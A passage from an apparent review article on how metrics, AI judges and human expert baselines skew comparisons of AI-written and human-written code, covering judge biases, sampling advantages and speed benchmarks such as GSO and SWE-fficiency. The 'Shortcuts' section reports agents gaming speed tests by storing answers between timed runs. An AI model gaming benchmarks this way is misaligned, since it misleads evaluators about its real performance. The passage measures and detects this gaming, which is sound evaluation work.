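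Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* that their AI judges had the opposite bias and scored code too harshly. They started with working programs and had models damage them to different degrees, from poor variable names to missing logic. A human expert then scored each program from 0 (needs a complete rewrite) to 5 (ready to use). Excluding the programs that scored 0, the expert's scores averaged 2.94. Two newer models, each using three judging methods, gave averages between 1.39 and 2.36.

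Most of the AI-written functions in Crupi's study failed their tests, so a judge had more opportunities to be too generous than too harsh, while Wang's programs were spread evenly over the scale, so a judge could be wrong in either direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that their judges were harsh because developers train models to be helpful, which encourages them to point out faults. Their study has no separate group of human-written code, so it can't show whether this harshness lowers the scores of human-written or AI-written code more.

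### What changes a judge's verdict

Developers want more than correct code, and AI judges are poor at predicting their other preferences. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) studied code completion, chat and edits to existing code. For each setting, they collected about 500 choices that developers had made between two AI-written answers. They asked 13 AI judges to make the same choices, showing them each pair in both orders, and discarded verdicts that changed with the order. The best judge in each setting still agreed with developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance.

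To find out why, the researchers had a model compare each pair of answers on qualities such as clarity and robustness, then estimated how much each quality influenced the developers and the judges. In chat, the judges gave too much weight to explanations and too little to details specific to the user's problem. In completion, they overvalued code that matched the request logically and undervalued explicit, clear code. In one example, the developer chose a completion that spelled out the first case separately, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose a more compact one. In edits, clarity also mattered more to the developers than to the judges.

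The study shows that a generator that writes long explanations in chat would do better with these judges than with developers. It doesn't show whether the judges prefer AI code to human code, because both answers in every pair came from AI systems.

A false claim that an expert wrote the code usually changes the share of programs an AI judge accepts by only a few percentage points, and it can make the judge either more lenient or stricter. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took correct and incorrect contest solutions by human programmers, removed the comments and added misleading cues, one of which was a comment saying that an expert had written the code. With that comment, GPT-4o accepted more of the wrong Java programs, so its accuracy on them fell from 63.3% to 59.0%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet became stricter with correct C++ programs, and accepted 60.7%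 instead of 65.2%.

Other cues mattered more. A comment attributing the code to a beginner cut Claude's acceptance of correct JavaScript programs from 67.2% to 48.4%. The words "correct code" raised the acceptance rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 49.0% to 83.3% for correct Python programs and from 16.5% to 41.9% for wrong ones.

Long variable names also made an AI judge more lenient, even when the names were meaningless. When Moon and colleagues replaced the variable names in Python programs with 24 random letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 48.2% of the wrong programs, up from 36.5%. Names of one random letter made it stricter. Leniency towards long names may favour AI systems, which tend to choose longer names than people do, but the researchers did not test meaningful long names.

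In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) audited three AI judges by changing only what the prompt said about the code. Each judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, and a note described the first answer favourably or otherwise set it apart. On code-writing tasks without a note, the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, chose correctly 61.0% of the time when the correct answer came first and 44.3% when it came second. With a note describing the first answer's tone as confident and the second's as hesitant, those figures became 92.6% and 8.4%, because the judge chose the first answer almost every time.

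A note saying that the first answer came from the judge's own model family had a much smaller effect. The same judge's figures became 63.5% and 46.2%, which shows no clear preference for the labelled answer. The GPT judge's accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.9 points on the three types of task, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only with the correct answer first. Naming a well-known model could have a larger effect. It raised the GPT judge's accuracy from 80.0% to 82.5% on code writing, but lowered it from 77.5% to 62.5% on choosing a correct test.

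The studies seem to disagree about length. When Moon and colleagues lengthened programs by adding eight functions that were never used, Gemini accepted more of them, both correct and wrong. Zhao's audit only described the answers' length. All three judges were less likely to choose the first answer when a note called it extended and highly detailed and the other concise and to the point. Judges may favour longer code but be less likely to choose an answer when it is described as long.

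The unused functions would lower a program's maintainability index, because they add lines and volume, but they made the AI judge more likely to favour the program.

### Why use these measures at all?

Formulas are cheap to run, need only the source code, and always give the same code the same score. People are slower. The main expert in Wang's study spent 14 hours on 1,962 programs, even with test results and other reports already prepared. An AI judge costs more to run than a formula but also needs no tests or reference implementation.

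These measures can help catch problems that tests miss. Crupi's group found that for 26 of 230 Java problems from an established benchmark, a function that was empty or just returned a fixed value passed every test. A formula or a judge could flag such a function. A vulnerability scanner can also find dangerous code that gives the right output on every test.

AI judges sometimes agree with the evidence. When the correct program came first and the prompt had no misleading note, Zhao's GPT judge chose it in 97% of the easy code-writing pairs but only 60% of the hard ones. Wang's judges were better at ranking programs than at scoring them. Developers also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. On 30 shared examples in each of Mittal's settings, the human annotators' majority view matched the original user's choice only 67% to 83% of the time.

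AI judges are weakest when the code has already passed its tests. In Wang's study, they could barely tell polished programs from clumsy ones that also worked. Metrics that measured similarity to a reference did better, but they had an advantage because the polished programs were either the references themselves or rewrites derived from them.

### Checking a score with a second metric

A simple check for metric-specific bias is to score the same code with a second reasonable metric and see whether the ranking holds. The table shows how much can change in Cotroneo's Python data when the same warnings from the general-purpose checker are counted in three ways. The last column is estimated from the average length of each author's functions.

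| Author | Total warnings | Functions with at least one warning | Warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 429,247 | 55.5% | 118 |
| ChatGPT | 185,110 | 38.7% | 94 |
| DeepSeek | 319,643 | 61.0% | 217 |
| Qwen | 574,916 | 62.5% | 451 |

DeepSeek's code has fewer total warnings than the humans' code but does worse on the other two counts. Its total is lower because DeepSeek writes less code and because each function that has warnings has fewer of them.

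ChatGPT's code has fewer warnings than the human code on all three counts, but this lead depends heavily on one rule. Nearly half of the warnings about human code (202,259) are for using a part of a class that its author had marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose, especially within their own project. Without that rule, the human code has about 227,000 warnings and ChatGPT's about 178,000, which lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 1.3. Also without that rule, ChatGPT's code has more warnings per 1,000 lines, about 91 compared with 63 for the humans. ChatGPT also does worse than the humans on vulnerabilities. Its code does have fewer warnings per task, but that does not show that ChatGPT wrote better code.

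The second metric must depend on different features from the first. Checking the maintainability index against the number of lines would prove little, because the index mostly measures length. It is also best to choose the second metric before seeing the scores, since anyone who tries enough metrics will find one that gives the answer they want. For an AI judge, the first step is to swap the order of the answers, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, and to remove comments about the author or the quality of the code. A judge from another model family can then score the same code, although it may share the first judge's weaknesses. Tests, vulnerability scans and project maintainers' verdicts provide more independent evidence.

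A ranking that holds under two metrics can still be wrong if both omit the same aspect of quality. For example, a function would score better on both cyclomatic complexity and the maintainability index if its input checks were removed. Testing both versions on a few malformed inputs would reveal the difference, because only the version with the checks rejects them.

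## How can differences among experts make an equal generator look better?

Comparisons usually use several experts, or one whom the benchmark's builders happened to choose. Experts prefer different designs, and some do much better work than others. A generator tends to be more uniform and can easily try again. It can therefore outscore equally good experts because its code is more typical, because the experts' results are few and uneven, or because it had more attempts.

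### Typical code scores well against scattered experts

Picture each expert's solution as a point, with similar solutions close together. The points scatter around a centre *c*, and their average squared distance from it is the variance, *s*. For two experts' solutions *x* and *y*:

```
average of |x − y|² = average of |x − c|² + average of |y − c|² = 2s
average of |c − y|² = s
```

The first line assumes that the experts work independently, so their departures from the centre are unrelated. If a generator writes the central solution, its average squared distance from the experts is then half the average squared distance between two experts. If the metric is 1 minus the squared distance and *s* is 0.2, the experts average 0.60 against one another and the generator averages 0.80 against them.

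The generator can outscore the experts without matching their centre exactly. If its solutions vary by *g* around a point whose squared distance from the experts' centre is *b*, its average squared distance from an expert is *s* + *g* + *b*. It outscores the experts whenever *g* + *b* is less than *s*. If *g* and *b* were both 0.05, it would score 0.70.

Programs can't be averaged like points, but much the same thing happens if we treat a program as a series of choices. Suppose a task involves ten independent choices, and on each one 70% of experts take the common option and 30% the rare one. Two experts agree on a choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so they average 5.8 matches out of 10. A generator that always takes the common option agrees with an expert 70% of the time, so it averages 7. Whatever the percentages, always taking the most common option scores at least as well on average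 as the experts do. Yet fewer than 3% of these experts would write the generator's program, because that requires taking the common option all ten times (0.7¹⁰).

The typical program may also be bad, especially if it mixes incompatible designs. Say half the experts store prices in dollars and half in cents, and the metric compares two parts of the program, one that reads a price and one that prints it. Two experts match on both parts half the time and on neither the other half, so they average one match. A program that stores dollars but prints the number as if it were cents matches exactly one part of every expert's program, so it also averages one match, even though it prints $10 as 10 cents. If it also takes the common option on the ten other choices, it averages 8 matches out of 12, while the experts average 6.8.

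Scoring each program against only the closest reference, as the APPS researchers did, would expose this mixture. If the reference set contains several examples of both designs, each expert's program will match some reference on both parts, while the mixture will match any reference on only one part. This method helps less when experts differ in many small, unrelated ways, because then no reference is much closer than the others.

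All of this applies to metrics that score code higher for resembling a reference, including an AI judge that compares the two. If the metric is running time, code doesn't score higher for being typical.

### When human translators scored below machines

*Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020) documents this problem in an annual machine translation competition, which had two independent human translations for some language pairs. The researchers asked the designers of automatic metrics to score each human translation using the other as the reference. From English into German, BLEU and other metrics that match words or characters ranked around ten machine systems above each of the human translations. People who rated the same translations had ranked one human translation first and the other fourth.

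The researchers also had a third German version, for which linguists had paraphrased an existing human translation as freely as they could without changing its meaning. When this paraphrase was the reference, nearly every metric ranked both human translations above all the machine systems. The table shows the averages for the two top-rated machine systems and the human translation that had come fourth.

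| Measure | OPPO (machine) | Tohoku (machine) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics, ordinary reference | 10.05 | 10.09 | 9.14 |
| Metrics, paraphrased reference | 11.93 | 12.07 | 15.74 |
| Competition's raters | 87.39 | 88.62 | 85.10 |
| Professional linguists | 73.66 | 74.70 | 84.09 |

The competition's raters, a mix of researchers and crowd workers, ranked the human translator last of the three, as did the scores based on the ordinary reference. Ten professional linguists rated the translations again and ranked the human first by a wide margin.

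The linguists who wrote the paraphrase apparently started from the human translation in the table, so using the paraphrase as a reference would favor that translation. Most metrics did rank it above the other human translation, contrary to the raters. But the other human translation also beat every machine, and the professional linguists compared the translations with the English source, so neither result depends on this bias.

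The effect also varied by language. From Chinese into English, most metrics placed the human translation roughly where the raters had.

*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) offers an explanation. Translators tend to follow the word order and structure of the original sentence, so ordinary translations share a style, and a machine that adopts this style matches them more often. In the output of one winning system, the four-token sequence that most often matched the ordinary reference was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. When the reference was a paraphrase, the most frequent matches carried more meaning, such as the magnitude of an earthquake.

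They tested this on three versions of a translation system, two of which used techniques known to make the output more natural. People rated the plain version lowest, at 84.5, and the others at 86.1 and 87.8. With the ordinary reference, the plain version had the highest BLEU score, at 39.4, and the others scored 34.6 and 37.9. With a paraphrased reference, the scores were 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, the same order as the human ratings.

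Adding more ordinary references did little to help. Across 22 systems, BLEU's agreement with human ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.72 with the original reference and 0.75 with a second ordinary one added. It was 0.79 with a single paraphrased reference and 0.75 with all four available references pooled. The paraphrase was a better standard for ranking the systems than the original reference, even though raters judged it a less accurate translation (81.8 versus 85.3).

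A biased reference can also mislead developers who use it to improve their systems. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, a 2020 follow-up, tuned a system on paraphrased references. People preferred its translations, but it scored 5 BLEU points lower on ordinary references, so developers relying only on that score would have rejected the better system.

For code, the equivalent of a paraphrased reference is a correct solution with a deliberately different design. Five experts from the same team may supply five versions of one design, so a sixth adds little. The translation studies don't show how large the effect is for programs, because programmers have no source sentence whose structure they can copy. But programmers do share house styles, textbooks and popular libraries, which may also make their solutions similar.

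### Which experts did the generator beat?

Even when the metric rewards quality instead of resemblance, the experts can be too few and too uneven to give a stable baseline. Suppose five experts score 40, 55, 70, 85 and 90 on a task and a generator scores 75. The generator beats their mean (68) and median (70) but loses to the best two. A benchmark with a smaller budget would have hired only one or two of them. The table shows how often the generator would win if those experts were picked at random from the five.

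| Human baseline | Chance that the generator wins |
|---|---|
| One expert | 60% |
| Mean of two experts | 70% |
| Better of two experts | 30% |
| Mean of all five | 100% |
| Best of all five | 0% |

A headline could describe a win on any of these rows as beating human experts.

Even the mean of all five experts' scores is an imprecise benchmark. The scores have a standard deviation of 20.8, so the standard error of the mean is 20.8 / √5, or 9.3. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.776 standard errors either way, from about 42 to 94. This assumes that the five are a random sample of the relevant experts and that scores in the wider group are roughly normally distributed. The generator's 75 is well inside the interval, so we can't tell from these data whether it is better or worse than the average expert. If the mean and spread stayed the same, it would take about 37 experts to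 narrow the interval enough to exclude 75.

Spreads this wide are realistic. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) recruited skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the study's longer tasks. If a benchmark used one such attempt per task as its reference, each reference would have about an even chance of being a failure, while keeping only the successful attempts would set a baseline well above the average professional's performance.

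*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests an AI system that builds agents for business tasks, and the results depend heavily on which person the system is compared with. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. The benchmark compares each person separately with the mean of three builds by the AI system, and treats neither person's work as the correct answer. Neither side was consistently ahead, but the AI system scored below the stronger person on most tasks and beat neither person on three. The people could also use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline represents experts with AI help. All three builds were successful, and if any others failed, leaving them out makes the AI system look better.

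A small study of software requirements, rather than code, shows the contrast between a uniform generator and varied experts. In *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, Hymel and Johnson (2025) asked 50 people to describe software they wanted. GPT-4 used a single prompt to turn each description into a list of requirements, and a freelance expert did the same in an hour. The researchers tried to hire a different expert for each project. The people who had described the software then scored both documents from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted the original idea.

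GPT-4's documents scored consistently high, averaging 1.12 points more than the experts' documents, whose scores varied much more. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.8 points for the difference, so GPT-4's lead over the average freelancer was probably not chance. But the wide spread means some clients rated their human-written document very highly, and the study can't show how GPT-4 would compare with a consistently good expert.

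The conditions also held the experts back. Requirements work normally takes weeks of conversation with the client, and these experts could not ask any questions. The clients apparently always saw GPT-4's document as "Document 01", so the order may have influenced them too. Their ratings of how complete the two documents were did not differ significantly.

### Ten tries against one

Suppose a generator and an expert are equally good, meaning their attempts come from the same distribution of scores. The generator makes ten attempts and keeps the best, while the expert makes one. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to score highest, and ten of them belong to the generator, so it wins with probability 10/11, or 91%. In general, if one side makes *k* attempts and the other makes *m*, the first wins with probability *k*/(*k* + *m*).

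The lead appears whatever the shape of the score distribution, but the shape determines how large it looks. If scores are normal, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten averages about 75. A reader who saw "75 against 60" would probably take it for a real difference in skill.

The calculation assumes no ties, independent attempts, and a generator that can tell which attempt is best. Ten attempts by one model often resemble each other, which reduces the advantage, and ten identical attempts would win only half the time. If the generator has to choose without seeing the scores, its gain is limited by how well it can judge the attempts. If the scores are noisy, it may pick an attempt that scored well by luck, and its lead will shrink when someone measures the same code again.

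Comparing the experts' best attempt with a model's average can also favour the experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models and people design machine-learning experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, while each model's result was an average over six runs. If a model were as good as the experts, one of its runs would beat the better of two experts only a third of the time.

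Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how much the models relied on seeing their scores. On four tasks, they hid the scoring rule and the practice scores from two models. The models' efficiency relative to the experts fell to 49% and 40% of its former level, but neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the comparison on these harder versions was no longer equal.

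### The time limit can decide the winner

Counting attempts can be unfair, because an expert may write and discard several drafts in one attempt. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024), compared people and AI agents by total working time instead. The researchers collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts on seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a training program run faster.

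They put the different tasks on one scale by setting the supplied starting solution at 0 and a strong reference solution at 1:

```
scaled score = (result − start) / (reference − start)
```

About 82% of the expert attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. An agent that scored 0.9 would therefore have scored below the reference but above most of the expert attempts.

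The scale is sensitive to weak references. If the start is worth 50 points, the reference 90 and the agent's result 82, the agent scores 0.8. If a second task has the same start but the reference is worth only 52 and the agent's result 58, the agent scores 4.0. Its average is 2.4, more than twice the reference's score of 1, even though its result was worse than the reference on the first task.

In *RE-Bench*, whether experts or agents won depended on the total time allowed. Each side could divide that time among several attempts and keep the best. For example, 32 hours is enough for four eight-hour attempts by experts or 64 half-hour runs by an agent.

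| Total time per task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

*PaperBench* (2025) found a similar pattern when people and agents tried to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. OpenAI's o1 led at first, but the human baseline overtook it after 24 hours. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper. This comparison covered only four papers, and the human baseline was the best of three attempts. After the first week, only the best of the three people continued, so the later part of the human curve shows a selected expert.

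This pattern is weaker with newer models. In *TasteVal*, people and models had the same limits of 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours overall. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the expert baseline and used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently. Newer models also keep improving for longer. Only 21% of runs by GPT-5 improved their result after the first 30 processor hours, compared with 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1. However, *TasteVal* provides little evidence about writing code, because the same AI agent wrote the code for both the people and the models.

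Costs also differed greatly, even with equal computing time. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. For the price of one expert attempt, the model could have made 32 runs and kept the best. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore suggest that their comparison may understate what a model could do for the same money. However, the limit on processor time did not count the hours a model or a person spent thinking between experiments, when a model can produce a great deal of text.

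The budget can also change the ranking of AI systems. When Mang and colleagues estimated how their agents would perform under different spending limits, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the lowest limits and Opus 5.5 at the highest. DeepSeek's lead depends on the price assumed for its output. No single budget is correct, since a company with an hour to fix a fault and a research group with a month to spare need different answers. A benchmark can report scores at several budgets, in both time and money, and show where the leading system changes.

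### Scoring experts by the same rule

A fair comparison needs the experts' own score, and scoring their code against itself would give them full marks for resemblance. *Leave-one-expert-out scoring* avoids this by removing one expert at a time from the reference set. The benchmark scores that expert against the remaining references, scores the generator against the same ones, and repeats this for every expert:

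```
experts' score    = average over i of score(expert i, references without i)
generator's score = average over i of score(generator, references without i)
```

If each of five experts is scored against the other four, the generator must also be scored against those sets of four. Scoring it against all five would give it an extra chance to match a reference. The number of references can change the score, as it did for the human translations in the original BLEU experiment.

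The same method works for the five experts who scored between 40 and 90. It tests whether each expert's score, and then the generator's score of 75, is higher than the mean score of the other four experts.

| Expert left out | Mean of the other four | Expert's result | Generator's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75.00 | Loses | Ties |
| 55 | 71.25 | Loses | Wins |
| 70 | 67.50 | Wins | Wins |
| 85 | 63.75 | Wins | Wins |
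| 90 | 62.50 | Wins | Wins |

The generator beats the experts' average four times and ties it once. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many members of a group can beat its average, and the experts themselves do so three times out of five.

Leave-one-expert-out scoring does not remove the advantage of being typical. Mathur's group used the two-expert version, and the human translations still scored below the machine translations. In the example with scattered solutions, the method still gives the experts 0.60 and the central generator 0.80. It does make the generator's lead easier to interpret, because no single solution can average more than 0.80 against that population of experts. A score between 0.60 and 0.80 shows only that the generator is closer to the centre than the average expert. Finding out whether its code is also better requires adding references with different designs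 or using a metric that doesn't reward resemblance.

The generator and the experts should also get the same number of attempts. The simplest method is to compare one randomly chosen generator run with one randomly chosen expert attempt, and report how often the generator wins. If people normally give the generator ten tries, the benchmark can compare its best of ten with the best attempt from ten experts, or at least report the single-try result next to the best-of-ten result. Whoever picks the best try should use different tests from those that give the final score, so that a lucky measurement doesn't count twice.

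Each result also needs an interval that reflects the small number of tasks, runs and experts. On the seven *TasteVal* tasks that both of Anthropic's newest models attempted, Opus 5.5 was 2.25 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.16 to 4.29. Fable 5.1 was 1.68 times as efficient, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' runs, but they kept the best expert on each task fixed, so the intervals don't fully reflect how much the baseline could have changed with different experts.

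Readers also need to know how the experts worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how much time and what resources the human participants had. It warns that a poorly run human test can set the baseline too low. Its example report gives the experts' mean as 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, and says they did best in their own specialities. Microbiologists, for instance, average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery. A system that scored 65% on every topic would beat the overall mean but score below the microbiologists on modifying pathogens.

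## What does running faster than an expert's code show?

A benchmark can time code directly, and code can keep getting faster until it reaches the limits of the hardware, so generated code can run much faster than an expert's. The usual score is a *speed-up ratio*, the running time of the expert's code divided by that of the generated code, so it depends equally on how much the expert and the generator each optimized their code.

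In early tests, experts' code was generally faster than AI-written code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, describes several benchmarks that timed models' code against a fast human solution for each task. One of them, EffiBench, tested 42 models on problems from the programming-practice site LeetCode and found their code generally slower. Agents now match or beat experts on many tasks, but the number depends on how the benchmark averages its results, how good the expert's code is and whether anyone has removed the shortcuts.

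### Which average?

Suppose a generator's code takes 1 second on each of three tasks, while the experts' code takes 0.5, 1 and 4 seconds. The speed-up ratios are 0.5, 1 and 4, and there are three common ways to average them:

```
Arithmetic mean:  (0.5 + 1 + 4) / 3         = 1.83
Geometric mean:   (0.5 × 1 × 4)^(1/3)       = 1.26
Harmonic mean:    3 / (1/0.5 + 1/1 + 1/4)   = 0.92
```

The generator is 83% faster than the experts by the arithmetic mean and 8% slower by the harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean happens to equal the ratio of the total times, 5.5 seconds to 3, because the generator took equally long on every task. That ratio would suit someone who runs each task equally often. The harmonic mean is based on the generator's time as a share of the expert's, which is 200%, 100% and 25% on the three tasks, or 108% on average. Taking twice as long as the expert on one task therefore raises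 that average more than being four times as fast on another lowers it.

The arithmetic mean can also give contradictory results. If we invert the ratios to measure how much faster the experts' code was, they become 2, 1 and 0.25, with an arithmetic mean of 1.08, so each side appears faster than the other on average. The geometric mean avoids this because inverting the ratios also inverts the mean, from 1.26 to 0.79.

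However, the geometric mean can let a huge gain hide a serious loss. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a change that makes one test ten times slower and another 1,000 times faster. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 10, while the harmonic mean is 0.2. They had seen agents make such lopsided changes, so they used the harmonic mean to combine the tests within each GSO task.

### Matching experts on GSO

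To build GSO, Shetty and colleagues had a language model search the histories of popular open-source projects for commits (saved changes to the code) that seemed intended to make the code faster. A model then wrote tests that ran the affected code on realistic tasks, such as resizing images or generating text. The researchers ran these tests on the code before and after each commit, kept the commits that made it significantly faster on several tests, and reviewed those by hand. The experts' commits in the final 102 tasks average 108 lines, and about 60% of the tasks call for changes outside Python, in languages such as C.

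The main metric is called Opt@1:

```
relative speed = harmonic mean, over the tests, of
                 (time with expert's patch / time with agent's patch)
solved         = patch is correct and relative speed ≥ 0.95
Opt@1          = share of tasks solved in one attempt
```

An agent could score 100% on Opt@1 even if its code ran slightly slower than the expert's on every task. It could also score 0% if its patches were all correct but reached only 94% of the expert's speed.

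None of the first agents reached 5%, and GPT-4o solved no tasks. Broken code was only part of the problem, since the best model, Claude 4.0, wrote correct patches for 70% of the tasks. Giving two of the other models ten attempts per task raised their scores only to about 15%. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) later found a similar gap between making code faster and reaching a reference's speed. GPT-5.4 was the most reliable at making code faster, but GPT-5 was better at reaching the reference's speed.

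Scores on GSO have since risen. On 30 April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 led the public ranking with 41.18%, or 42 of the 102 tasks (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*). It still fell short of the experts on most tasks. Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have come out since.

The score also depends on the software around the model. *PerfAgent* shows an agent where a program spends its time and has the agent improve its patch, for up to five rounds. With PerfAgent, GPT-5.1 solved 39.2% of the GSO tasks, twice as many as it solved with OpenHands, the agent software behind the public ranking.

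### When a few failures decide the score

Unlike Opt@1, the score on SWE-fficiency, a similar benchmark with 498 tasks, gives credit for beating the expert. Each task's score is the agent's speed-up divided by the expert's, and the final score is the harmonic mean over all tasks. A failed patch counts as if the agent had left the code unchanged, so it scores 1 divided by the expert's speed-up.

*PerfAgent* reports Opt@1 for both benchmarks because this penalty depends heavily on how much the expert sped up the program. Suppose an agent ties with the expert on nine tasks and fails the tenth. If the expert had made the tenth program twice as fast, the agent's final score is 10/(9 + 2), or 0.91. If the expert had made it 100 times as fast, the score is 10/(9 + 100), or 0.09. Opt@1 would be 90% in both cases.

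Chen, Sun and colleagues measured how much an agent's few worst tasks affect its score. They compared eight agents that appear in both public rankings, all built on OpenHands with different models. On SWE-fficiency, each agent's worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum that determines its score. For the agent with Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for a third of the sum.

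The researchers then recalculated the SWE-fficiency scores with a cap, so that no task could count against an agent more than twice as heavily as a tie with the expert. The table shows five of the eight agents.

| Model | GSO tasks solved | SWE-fficiency score | Score with cap | Tasks faster than expert (of 498) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 0.952 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 0.944 | 259 |
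| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.904 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.888 | 235 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.867 | 228 |

An agent that matched the speed of the expert's code on every task would score 1 on SWE-fficiency. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.155, less than a sixth of that, although its code was faster than the expert's on more than half of the tasks. Someone could therefore truthfully report either that the model usually beats experts or that it scores far below them.

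The order of the agents also changes. GPT-5 ranks second of the eight on SWE-fficiency but seventh on GSO, and the official rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs of agents differently. Rescoring the SWE-fficiency results with a pass mark like GSO's still leaves six pairs in a different order, so the choice of tasks also matters. Chen, Sun and colleagues do not propose their cap as the correct one, and a user who cannot tolerate a single very slow operation might prefer the original formula.

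### How reliable are the experts' speed-ups?

Using a speed ratio assumes that the expert's patch makes the program faster. Chen, Sun and colleagues checked this for 740 expert patches from three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf. They ran each patch three times on each of four types of cloud computer and checked whether it still met its own benchmark's rule for selecting tasks.

| Benchmark | Expert patches | Faster than original code in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
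|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |

The fall from 91 to 39 for GSO is less alarming than it looks. GSO's rule generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast, so a patch can fail because one test ran only 15% faster on one machine. Most of these patches are still real improvements for an agent to match.

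A more basic problem with SWE-Perf is that most of its experts' speedups were too small to distinguish from timing noise, even though its timings were no noisier than those of the other two benchmarks. When an expert's patch makes almost no difference, an agent can match it by leaving the code unchanged.

Noise also affects narrow wins on the better benchmarks. Across the 12 runs of a typical SWE-fficiency patch, the expert's gain varied by 2.41 percentage points of the original running time, or about 5% of the time that remained after the expert's change. Claude Opus 4.6's median ratio on this benchmark was 1.006, a lead of 0.6%. Some of the variation comes from differences between machines, which would affect the agent's code too, but a lead this small is still best read as a tie. The model's 258 wins probably include many such ties.

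Pooling the agents' submissions gives much better results than any single agent achieves. Chen, Sun and colleagues looked at ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose expert patches passed every check. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks. This result uses the best of the ten submissions for each task, chosen after the timings were known.

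On the other 66 tasks, the best AI-written patch was always correct and typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speed. In about half of these cases, it used the same broad kind of optimisation as the expert. The researchers conclude that the agents often found a useful idea but did not apply it as widely or as carefully as the expert did.

### Shortcuts

Speed benchmarks are prone to shortcuts because the score depends on how the benchmark measures speed. Many run the same program repeatedly to get a steady average, so a program can appear faster by saving the answer from one run and returning it in the next. *PerfAgent* reports scores before and after a detector removed patches that used this and other shortcuts. The loop-only agent in the table received timings and requests to keep improving, but none of PerfAgent's other feedback. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency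 tasks.

| Agent and benchmark | Opt@1 before | Opt@1 after |
|---|---|---|
| PerfAgent with GPT-5.1, GSO | 44.1% | 39.2% |
| PerfAgent with GPT-5.1, SWE-fficiency-Lite | 75% | 74% |
| Loop-only agent, SWE-fficiency-Lite | 62% | 44% |
| Loop-only agent with corrected timing, SWE-fficiency-Lite | 49% | 46% |
| OpenHands with Kimi-K2, GSO | 9.8% | 3.9% |

The loop-only agent lost 18 of its 62 successes when shortcuts were removed, and 14 of the 18 involved stored results. The researchers then changed the feedback so that the agent saw only the time of the first run. The number of shortcuts fell to three, and the share of genuine successes rose slightly, from 44% to 46%.

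The accuracy of the corrected scores depends on how well the detector identifies shortcuts. SWE-fficiency's detector had missed the most common ones, so the PerfAgent researchers combined it with the AI judge that GSO uses. The share of false successes, which was more than half for Kimi-K2 on GSO, also varies so much between agents that no single adjustment would correct every raw score.

Another defence is to time patches on held-out tests, as GSO does. SWE-fficiency times them on the workload it gave to the agent. *PerfAgent* attributes its agent's lower scores on GSO to this difference. The languages probably matter too, because experts changed code outside Python in 59% of the GSO tasks but only 12% of the SWE-fficiency-Lite ones. PerfAgent solved 50.0% of GSO's Python-only tasks and 31.7% of the rest. Even 50.0% is well below its 74% on SWE-fficiency-Lite, so the languages don't explain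 the whole difference.

### Specialising code or fitting the benchmark

It can be hard to tell a shortcut from good engineering. *PERFOPT-Bench* tested seven combinations of a model and agent software on 12 programs with planted inefficiencies. It measured speed-ups over the supplied program, not over an expert's version. A few speed-ups were far higher than the rest, so the researchers audited them by reading the records of how the agents had achieved them.

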